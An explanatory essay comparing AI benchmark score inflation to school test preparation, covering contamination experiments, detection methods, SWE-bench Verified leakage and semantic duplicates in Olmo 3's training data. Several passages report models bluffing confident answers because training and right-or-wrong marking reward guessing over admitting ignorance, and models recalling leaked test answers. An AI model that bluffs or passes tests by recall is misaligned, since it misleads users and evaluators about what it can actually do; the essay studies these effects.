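Even Ho and Polikoff's 2025 review takes its main figures on inflation from tests given between 1992 and 2009. Since 2015, federal law has required states to intervene in far fewer schools, so inflation may be smaller today. Derek Neal proposes reducing it by using two tests. The first would stay much the same each year to measure progress, and nobody's job would depend on it. The second would have rewards attached but would change its topics and question formats unpredictably, so that the safest way to prepare would be to teach the whole subject. Some of the obstacles are practical, since new kinds of question cost more to write and, as Koretz notes, parents and teachers often protest when an important test is unpredictable.

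## Where goals and rankings enter AI training

AI benchmarks resemble the tests used to hold schools accountable, since the model answers the questions but its developer gains or loses by the result. Research on students' goals therefore applies to AI only if something in a model's training acts as a goal. Research on score inflation applies if developers respond to benchmarks as schools respond to tests.

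Tests and rewards can affect what a model learns at four levels:

| Level | What counts as success | Comparison with others | Who can see the test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass over text | Giving a high probability to the text that comes next | None | Nobody needs to, but the text may contain it |
| Post-training | A correct answer, or one that people prefer | Between answers, often from the same model | Whoever builds the training tasks |
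| Developer | Higher scores on chosen benchmarks | With rival developers' models | The developer, unless the questions are secret |
| Market | Customers, investment and attention | Places on a leaderboard | Anyone, if the questions are public |

### Predicting text and earning rewards

Rank doesn't affect the first pass of training, because the penalty for a model's prediction doesn't depend on how well other models do.

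This objective doesn't simply favour memorising, either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a model that only reproduces documents from its training data. If those documents contained no errors, its output would contain none either, but the model would give any new document a probability of zero, which makes the penalty −ln *p* infinite.

In practice, much of the text a model has to predict during training is new to it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model. The model went through its main collection of nearly six trillion pieces of text roughly once, although the collection contained some documents more than once.

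Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, still have to be recalled because nobody can work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

In post-training, a reward for correct answers sets a task-based standard, because the model gets the same reward for a right answer however well other models do. Formally, this is closer to a mastery standard than to a rank. A rank-based reward would be given only for an answer that beat those of other models.

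A mastery goal includes an aim to develop competence, whereas a correctness reward is given for the right answer however the model reached it. Korn and Elliot's distinction between the aim and the standard helps explain this difference. The closest human comparison is probably a trainee pilot who has to demonstrate a fixed list of manoeuvres to an examiner.

Some training methods compare a model's own attempts with one another. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. They explain that methods such as GRPO give the model several attempts at one task and favour the successful ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model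 solves it about 70% of the time.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on people's preferences can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The model is then in a similar position to a student with an appearance goal, who benefits from looking able.

Ordinary right-or-wrong marking also encourages bluffing, so bluffing doesn't prove that a model learned from such rewards. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten of them right and scores 70. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 40. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks use right-or-wrong marking without such a deduction, and that developers who optimise for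 them encourage models to guess.

### Developers as students and as schools

Comparison with rivals matters mainly to developers. If a model's benchmark score rises from 60 to 70 while its competitors reach 75, it falls in the ranking. The rewards it received in training stay the same, but its developer now has a reason to train the next version differently.

Heiner (2026) explains in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* that these rankings are influential because many people need help choosing a model. Few have the time or expertise to examine how a benchmark works, so they rely on whichever leaderboard is popular. People have bet millions of dollars on the results of LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Heiner works for Surge AI, which sells training data and makes its own benchmarks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

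A developer can respond by looking for training material that will raise the score. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this often happens inadvertently. He says in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that people want good results on release day and ask what reward training could help. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes teams building training tasks similar to benchmark questions. Barber and Denain add that developers can use the same task to train a model or to test it.

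The developer chooses what to study, much like a competitive student who looks for hints about the exam, as in the learning agenda explanation. It also prepares a model to take the test, as a school prepares its students, and it can likewise respond with anything from better teaching to coaching.

Using benchmarks to guide training can produce real improvement. Ettinger and colleagues used a large set of benchmarks to choose Olmo 3's training data, but did not run four others until the model was ready for release. Compared with the previous 32-billion-parameter model, the new one scored 8.0 points higher in maths on the benchmarks used in development and 7.6 points higher on the held-out one. In coding, the gains were 19.2 and 13.6 points respectively. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so the comparison is rough, but much of the improvement evidently carried over to tests the team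 had not used to guide development.

Narrower preparation had worse results in an experiment by researchers at Apple, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top tenth. One model's documents matched ten standard benchmarks and another's matched 39 different ones. A third model used documents from an existing quality filter. Their average scores were:

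| Documents chosen for | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General quality | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the quality filter, aiming at the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1. The developer is in the same position as Maya, who revised only the five history topics she expected in the exam.

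Leaked test questions don't explain the gain. The researchers matched documents to the benchmarks' practice questions, and in a smaller run, removing text that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points. The loss on the other benchmarks is less certain, because the 39 tests come from a suite assembled by the makers of the quality filter. They had refined the filter using benchmark results, so it may have suited those tests unusually well.

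Matching training documents to a single benchmark had much larger effects. A model trained on text resembling HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, scored 28.7% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing scores 25%. A model trained on text resembling MMLU scored 53.0%. The model trained on text matched to the 39 varied benchmarks did at least as well on the ten other benchmarks as the model trained on quality-filtered text. Similarly, a school that prepares its pupils for enough different tests may end up teaching them most of the subject.

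### Sutskever's two students

In the same interview, Sutskever tried to explain why the models of 2025 did so well on hard tests but made elementary mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a user might ask a model to fix a bug, and the model would introduce a second one. When the user pointed out the second bug, the model would bring back the first.

Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve set problems against the clock. The first wants to be the best, practises for 10,000 hours and memorises all the techniques. The second thinks the subject is cool, practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers gather every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

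This comparison is intuitive, but the students differ in their goals, their amount of practice and presumably their talent, since the second did well with 1% as much practice. Sutskever himself credits the second student with an "it" factor.

Suppose a contest score is talent plus the benefit of practice. The first student has 50 points of talent and gains 40 from practice, while the second has 80 and gains 10. Both score 90. The second will probably do better in other work because of greater talent, not because practice harmed the first. To find out whether practice harmed the first student, we would have to compare that student with and without the extra 9,900 hours.

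The comparison does support the more modest claim that a high score is weaker evidence of general ability when it took a lot of preparation. Nicholls made nearly the same point about pupils whose classmates see them working hard. This is reason enough to be cautious about benchmark scores, even if heavy preparation does no damage.

It gives much less support to the idea that wanting to be the best makes people narrow. Senko and colleagues cite several studies in which students with normative goals in an introductory psychology course also did better in later psychology courses. These studies don't settle the matter, because the later exams may have been similar to the earlier ones and none of the students had practised for 10,000 hours.

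Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. He suggested that a model's first pass over text might amount to 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever replied that he didn't think this stage had a human equivalent. The comparison therefore leaves out a major part of a model's training. Before its contest training, a model takes in far more text than anyone could read, which might give it general skills to build on or just more examples that resemble the contest.

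### What does not carry over

Interest is central to research on mastery goals. It leads some students away from the syllabus and encourages them to continue with a subject after the course ends. During ordinary training, the developer chooses the model's data, so the developer's choices, not curiosity, can explain why the model learned one topic rather than another.

Grades may also harm students' learning partly by causing pressure and worry. A reward calculation can change a model without anything like worry, so the research on grades gives us no reason to expect that a model trained on scores will understand less.

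Beliefs about ability matter in Dweck's theory because students who think ability is fixed, and doubt their own, avoid hard problems to protect their reputation. A model can't refuse a training problem. Developers may leave out problems the model never solves, but they do so because the training method can't use them.

Even when a model chooses what to work on, human psychology may be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared five models with people. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Achievement goal research depends heavily on differences between individuals, which would be hard to find among such copies.

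These differences weaken the comparison between models and students, but they matter much less for interpreting test results. A gain that doesn't carry over to a well-matched audit test is inflated, whether or not the learner felt curiosity or anxiety.

A model doesn't get tired, but its developer has limited computing power, much as a student has limited study time. Training on one document uses computing power that could have gone to another. The Apple researchers found that the best share of the data to keep rose from the top 3% in small training runs to the top 30% in runs a thousand times larger. Large developers may therefore gain less from narrow selection than the results for small models suggest.

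AI benchmarks may be even easier to prepare for than school tests, because a system can be trained on the benchmark itself, like a class taught only from past papers. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) notes that language researchers used benchmarks both to train systems and to test them, whereas people take intelligence tests after learning to think elsewhere.

### What each comparison predicts

The student model treats the reward as the equivalent of a goal, so the kind of reward should determine how a model learns. In the school model, the important factor is which tests the developer prepares the model for. The two make different predictions:

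| Situation | Student model | School model |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards correct answers | Gains carry over to related tests | Gains are largest on the benchmarks developers watch |
| Training rewards rank instead, with the same material | The model memorises more and does worse on new questions | Little changes |
| The material moves closer to one benchmark, with the same reward | No special advantage on that benchmark | The benchmark score rises more than the audit score |
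| A new test replaces a popular one | Scores hold up if training rewarded correct answers | Scores drop, then recover as developers prepare |

Under the school model, the gap should appear on related tests, even if it doesn't appear on new questions from the same benchmark. It should also be wider for benchmarks that bring developers more customers or prestige.

A gap between two scores is not enough to confirm either model. *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real capability, hidden contamination and success on a small set of fixed examples. To separate these, researchers need to change one part of training while keeping the rest the same. The Apple experiment varied only the training material. Every model had the same objective, but different models did well on different tests, as the school model predicts.

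## Copied test questions and recalled answers

The Apple researchers checked that leaked test questions didn't explain their results. Other researchers have put known quantities of test questions into the training text to measure how much a model can gain from them and whether the gain is only recall, like Ana's.

### How test questions get into training data

Most benchmarks are public, and developers collect training text from the same web that hosts them. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the usual ways test questions get into training data. A program that copies websites may pick up the benchmark's own files, or a blog post or lesson that works through the questions. Question-and-answer collections used for post-training may contain benchmark items. Some developers may also add test questions on purpose.

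The material in a benchmark was often online before the benchmark existed. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test on charts from scientific papers, in the model's training text. The training data also included many images from MMMU-Pro, which draws on university exams and textbooks. These came mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document collections. Anthropic couldn't estimate how much this helped the model, so it left the MMMU-Pro score out of the report.

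A model doesn't necessarily recall everything in its training text. Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv questions so that the right answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. Unless the new questions were easier, remembered answers can't have contributed much to the original scores.

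Models are more likely to recall text that is repeated in their training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of models with one or eight billion parameters. They chose at random which items to leave out and which to repeat, up to 256 times. Models memorised an item better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the training data, so a password that appears once is easier to memorise from a small dataset than from a large one. Models could also forget items that appeared only early in training as they continued training on other text.

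### Models trained on known numbers of copies

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment on a test with written solutions, reported in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems. They trained dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions.

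With ten or fewer copies of the test questions, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen them. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models' scores rose more with the same number of copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed the questions. In one version they reworded each problem but kept its numbers, and in another they kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answer. The contaminated models got almost nothing right. They hadn't even learned a test-specific skill like Ben's, which would still have worked with different numbers.

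However, the uncontaminated models also scored close to zero, because models this small can't do competition maths. So the experiment can't show whether a model that already knows some maths would learn a method from leaked solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that recall and real reasoning may interact in large models in ways they couldn't observe.

A hundred copies also make up a much larger share of the training data for a small model than for a large one. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million pieces of text, and the smallest model trained on roughly 680 million, so 100 copies would be about a fifth of its training data. In a collection of six trillion pieces, like the one for Olmo 3, they would be about 0.002%. If proportion matters as much as Wei and colleagues found, 100 copies would have much less effect on a model trained on that collection, although larger models also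 memorise more readily.

Even one copy of the test in the training data affected the training penalty, −ln *p*. From their uncontaminated models, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the average penalty on MATH solutions could never fall below 3.594, however much computing power went into training. That limit corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7% for each correct piece of text. Almost every model trained on one or more copies had a penalty below it. With 316 copies, the estimated limit fell to 0.0347, or about 97% per piece. These limits are extrapolated from five small model sizes, so they are weak evidence of what a large clean model could do. The results do show that a leaked test can affect a model well before its score changes.

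Later training could weaken the effect of copied test questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times as much fresh text, the clean models got better at predicting MATH solutions, while the heavily contaminated ones got worse because the new text diluted the copies.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems raised the test scores of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and lowered the scores of those trained on more. The contaminated models usually improved on problems with changed numbers, as measured by the penalty, but they lost the memorised solutions, and on the original test this loss outweighed the improvement. A benchmark score can therefore fall as a model becomes more competent.

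### Why long solutions are harder to recall

A faint memory is enough for a model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. If the memory raises the probability of the right letter from 0.25 to 0.30 and the other three stay below 0.30, the model picks that letter.

To recite a written solution word for word, a model has to get every piece right. If it gives each correct piece a probability *q*, its chance of producing all *n* pieces is *qⁿ*. With *q* = 0.99, that is 82% for a solution of 20 pieces and under 2% for one of 400. A model that can do the maths can word a step differently and still reach the answer.

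This calculation assumes that the model sometimes picks a less probable piece. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often that happens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable piece, so a piece with probability 0.99 is certain to be chosen. At temperature 1 it chooses pieces in proportion to their probabilities, so the small chances of picking a different piece add up.

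Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The largest model with 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 pieces and nearly all of it on solutions of around 400.

In practice *q* isn't constant, since the part of a solution already written helps a model recall the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the penalty at piece *t* is roughly *E* + *At*^(−α), where *E*, *A* and α depend on the model and the number of copies. The chance of reciting a solution of *T* pieces is then about

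exp[−*E*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

If *E* is above zero, the model's chance of reciting a whole solution shrinks exponentially with length. If *E* is close enough to zero to ignore, the result depends on α. When α is below 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. When α is above 1, the penalties fall so quickly that their sum stays finite, and the chance stays above a fixed minimum however long the solution is. With *E* = 0, *A* = 0.5 and α = 2, for example, that minimum is 61%. Long answers give a benchmark some protection against recall, but enough repetition can overcome it.

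### Detecting copied questions

The most direct check is to search the training text for runs of words from the test. The training text of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, is public. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched this text for 15-word passages from the middle of problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Of the 346 problems long enough to test, 183 had a match.

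Most developers don't publish their training text, so Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for copies of test questions instead. They checked 513 questions from MMLU and flagged a question if its right answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

Checks for text overlap produce both false matches and missed copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) points out that two different multiple-choice questions can match because they share a set of answer options. A search for exact wording also misses semantic duplicates, which are problems with the same solution but different wording.

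A second method doesn't require access to the training text. The tester hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but has little reason to know which wrong options the examiner wrote. Reddy and Karmakar combined this with a test in which the model fills in a word missing from the question, and on average flagged 72.5% of the same 513 questions.

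That figure is almost certainly too high. People can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence, and the study didn't test models on new questions to see how often they do the same. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a hidden option exactly, but on 77% of questions it reproduced at least half of the option's words. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a special kind of memory, but a long-winded answer that happened to contain the right words would give the same result.

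In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated new questions from textbooks. Three leading models correctly guessed hidden answer options much more often on older benchmarks than on the new questions. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. For example, if the first three options are 10, 20 and 40, 80 is an obvious guess for the fourth.

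The third method gives a model the first part of a question and checks whether it can write the rest. Anand tested the method's accuracy on seven models, using recent problems from AIME, an American maths competition, that they were unlikely to have seen. No model completed a problem exactly when given 40% or 60% of it, but the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly when given 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to write with 80% given.

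A looser standard that accepts close matches, not just exact ones, had the same weakness. With 60% of each MATH-500 problem given, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Anand then counted a flag only if models from other families typically failed to complete the same problem. This cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall flag rate from 22.6% to 11.4%, and left each of the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family at 1.6% or less.

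The test can also miss contamination. Another research team found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems exactly. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on another model's answers to make one of Anand's seven models, which completed only 2.6%. That model may have lost the exact wording of the questions but kept some of the benefit of having seen them. Anand therefore treats a clean result as weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

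### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of leaked questions is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so they may be in the model's training text.

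OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For the clearest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Each model reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's identification code alone. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the examples show that the models had seen some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

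Recall is especially useful when a test is unfair. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and the engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the problem report. GPT-5.2 solved the task after its written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had such a parameter. A better programmer who didn't know about the later version could have failed.

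OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks with less sign of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too.

Anthropic also found signs of memorisation on SWE-bench but concluded that they don't explain Mythos Preview's high scores. It had a Claude model compare every repair with the original one and estimate the probability that the repair had been memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Removing the most suspicious 8 to 15% of tasks narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the suspicious tasks out of its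 headline scores for a later model, Opus 4.7.

This check can miss a model that remembers which file to change but writes its own fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark.

To find out how much such memories help, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote parts of the code and reworded the problem reports, while keeping the same faults to repair. They also tried the disguise on tasks newer than the model:

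| Model and tasks | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the most evidence of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Chen and colleagues infer from the last row that the disguise doesn't itself make tasks harder, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its score on the old tasks. The same proportional loss on the new ones would have been only four or five tasks out of 110, and random variation could mask a drop that small.

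Much of the drop in scores may also come from the models losing the use of knowledge that helps outside the benchmark. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, and it would also slow down a programmer who had worked on one of these projects for years. In one example, a model took 37 actions to repair the original code and 217 to make the same repair in the disguised version. The models kept most of their scores, so they were evidently doing more than recalling memorised repairs.

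The distinction between remembering a test and remembering the project it came from also matters for newer models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5 could continue a block of code almost word for word after seeing the first 40%. The model did so for 15.1% of the blocks in a coding benchmark and 14.5% of the blocks in other old code from the same projects. It had memorised parts of the projects but showed no sign of knowing the benchmark's tasks especially well.

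Some models reproduce far more existing code than others. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models had to build whole programs from a description. On 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, depending on the model, more than half of the 12-piece sequences in the code written by three Claude models also appeared in the original program. Eight other models did not reach that level on any task.

Benchmarks that use only projects created after a model's training data ends can still contain code the model has memorised, because programmers reuse old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) found strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of such projects. One of them combined several Java teaching projects, and similar material had been online since 2018.

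### Memorising first and generalising later

Recall and competence can develop in the same network, sometimes one after the other. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on some of the possible sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial), and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got the training sums right but failed the others. Much later, after more training on the same sums, they got the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

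One explanation is that a network needs larger internal numbers to store every answer separately than to use a general method. Many training procedures penalise large numbers, so they would gradually shift the network towards the general method even after it has memorised all the answers.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat memorising and generalising as two processes that run at different speeds. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to learn modular division and to memorise the same amount of random data, which has no rule to find. Small networks found the rule before they could have memorised the answers, so they generalised without delay. Larger networks memorised faster, so they tended to memorise first and generalise later.

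Memorising time depended mainly on *f*, the share of a network's storage capacity that the data would fill. The fitted formula is about 12.1 × exp(11.1*f*) passes through the data, which gives about 37 passes if the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if it would fill half. More data can therefore make memorising slower than generalising. Song and Ye predicted that, beyond a certain amount of data, networks of every size would at least sometimes generalise without delay, and they found this in the two largest cases they report.

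These networks had thousands of examples of a single rule, whereas a leaked benchmark question may be the only example of its kind in a model's training text. Repeating that question gives the model more chances to memorise the answer but no new information about how to solve it.

Language models learn many things at once, so they don't switch from memorising to generalising at a single point in training. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found only local switches, in which benchmark scores on particular groups of maths problems rose some time after the model had stopped improving on the related training text. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) objects that one study of large models tested them only after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the first pass of training produced the delay.

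A model that has memorised answers doesn't always learn the method with more training. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model reached about 98% on additions and subtractions like those it had trained on. It scored 0% on held-out problems combining 5 and 7, and longer training made no difference.

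## Training on material that resembles the test

A developer can remove every copied question from the training data and still train a model on material very like the test. The model may then do well on questions it has never seen, without recalling memorised answers, but it may have only a test-specific skill, like Ben's trick for squaring numbers that end in 5. If the only choices are memorised answers and competence, the model's skill has to count as competence.

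*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such skills in Olmo 3, whose training data is public. It tested the model on questions the model had trained on, new questions from the same benchmark, and a related benchmark.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if the two look different but learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item.

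For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that gives the volume of a sphere. Olmo 3's training data contains a function in another language, apparently C, that does the same job. (If it is C, the function is wrong, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1.)

Other pairs are less alike. Another MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string such as 10010. The researchers matched it with an exercise on finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. A model trained on the exercise but not the MBPP problem would still have to find this conversion, which seems closer to transfer than to copying.

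To find such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues used a program to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They did this for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of the text from earlier training, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem, they had a Gemini model judge up to 100 passages from each of five training datasets, taken from the most similar 0.1%.

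Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in the data for Olmo 3's reward training. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

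The MBPP result is convincing, because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates. I am less sure about CodeForces. With 500 passages to check for each problem, even a judge that wrongly flags one passage in 200 would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one by mistake. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many errors. The first judge also flagged none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, but there were only 23. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed some real duplicates and they searched only a small part of the early training text.

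A duplicate isn't necessarily an unfair advantage, either. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems looked different but could be solved with the same algorithm. Programming courses also teach standard algorithms through exercises, and nobody calls that cheating if the students can use them elsewhere.

### What developers' filters remove

Most developers still rely on searches for shared wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes removing 88,625 documents that shared eight-piece sequences with benchmark questions, but acknowledges that the method misses reworded or translated questions.

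Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found, with these results:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This is partly true by definition, since most semantic duplicates share few exact phrases with the test. But it means a developer can report a thorough search for copies and still have many duplicates in the training data.

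Some developers now search for test material by meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter for post-training data that shortlists suspicious examples, which a language model then checks for copies, paraphrases and "method leakage". The filter removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data. These examples matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks, far below the rates for MBPP and CodeForces, though the benchmarks, the data and the definition of a match all differ.

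A stricter filter would have its own drawbacks. MBPP includes problems such as finding the even numbers in a list or the elements two lists have in common. A developer who deleted every training example that teaches these skills would delete much of elementary programming.

### Separating recall, test-specific skill and transfer

Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half to find out what models learn from duplicates. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark, using True Detective for the MuSR mysteries and HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, for MBPP.

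The semantic duplicates of a MuSR mystery were new stories with the same solution. In the most heavily altered version, all the facts about the innocent suspect also changed. For MBPP, the duplicates were reworded exercises with different working solutions.

The scores allow a rough division of each gain on the questions the model had seen:

recall = gain on seen questions − gain on unseen questions

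test-specific skill = gain on unseen questions − gain on the related test

transfer = gain on the related test.

When Olmo 3 trained on exact copies of half of MBPP, for example, its score on that half rose from 46.4% to 63.0%, a gain of 16.6 points. It gained 2.4 points on the unseen half and lost 6.1 on HumanEval. Recall is therefore 16.6 − 2.4 = 14.2 points, test-specific skill is 2.4 − (−6.1) = 8.5 and transfer is −6.1. These add up to the original 16.6. The other results, in percentage points, are:

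| Training material | Seen | Unseen | Related test | Recall | Test-specific skill | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 21.9 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, most altered duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 | −0.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 | 14.2 | 8.5 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 11.7 |

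Spiesberger and colleagues report the scores but not this division, which is only approximate. Each score has a standard error of about 2 to 4 points. The MuSR gains of more than 20 points are much too large to be chance, but the 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP questions could be chance. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, either. The −4.5 for test-specific skill means only that the score rose more on HumanEval than on unseen MBPP questions, not that the model unlearned something specific to MBPP.

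The MuSR results are hard to describe as either memorising or competence. Training on exact copies helped the model just as much on mysteries it hadn't seen, so it wasn't recalling the culprits. But its score on True Detective didn't change. One plausible reason is that the MuSR mysteries all come from the same kind of template, with facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. A model that learns to check for these can use that method on every MuSR mystery, but perhaps not on mysteries by other authors.

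True Detective is a poor check on this, however. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on it before the extra training, when guessing would give about 24%. Some of the 21.9 points in the test-specific column may therefore reflect improvement in a broader skill, which True Detective was too hard to show.

On MBPP, training on exact copies seems to have produced mostly recall. The exercises have less in common than the mysteries do, so memorising one solution may not help much with the next. The semantic duplicates raised the seen score by only about half as much, but the model seems to have learned some programming from them. Their code also had explanatory comments, which may have helped as much as the variety.

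Training on passages that resembled the test wasn't enough to raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the passages most similar to the benchmark questions, excluding duplicates. Its scores on MuSR and MBPP barely changed, and its ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

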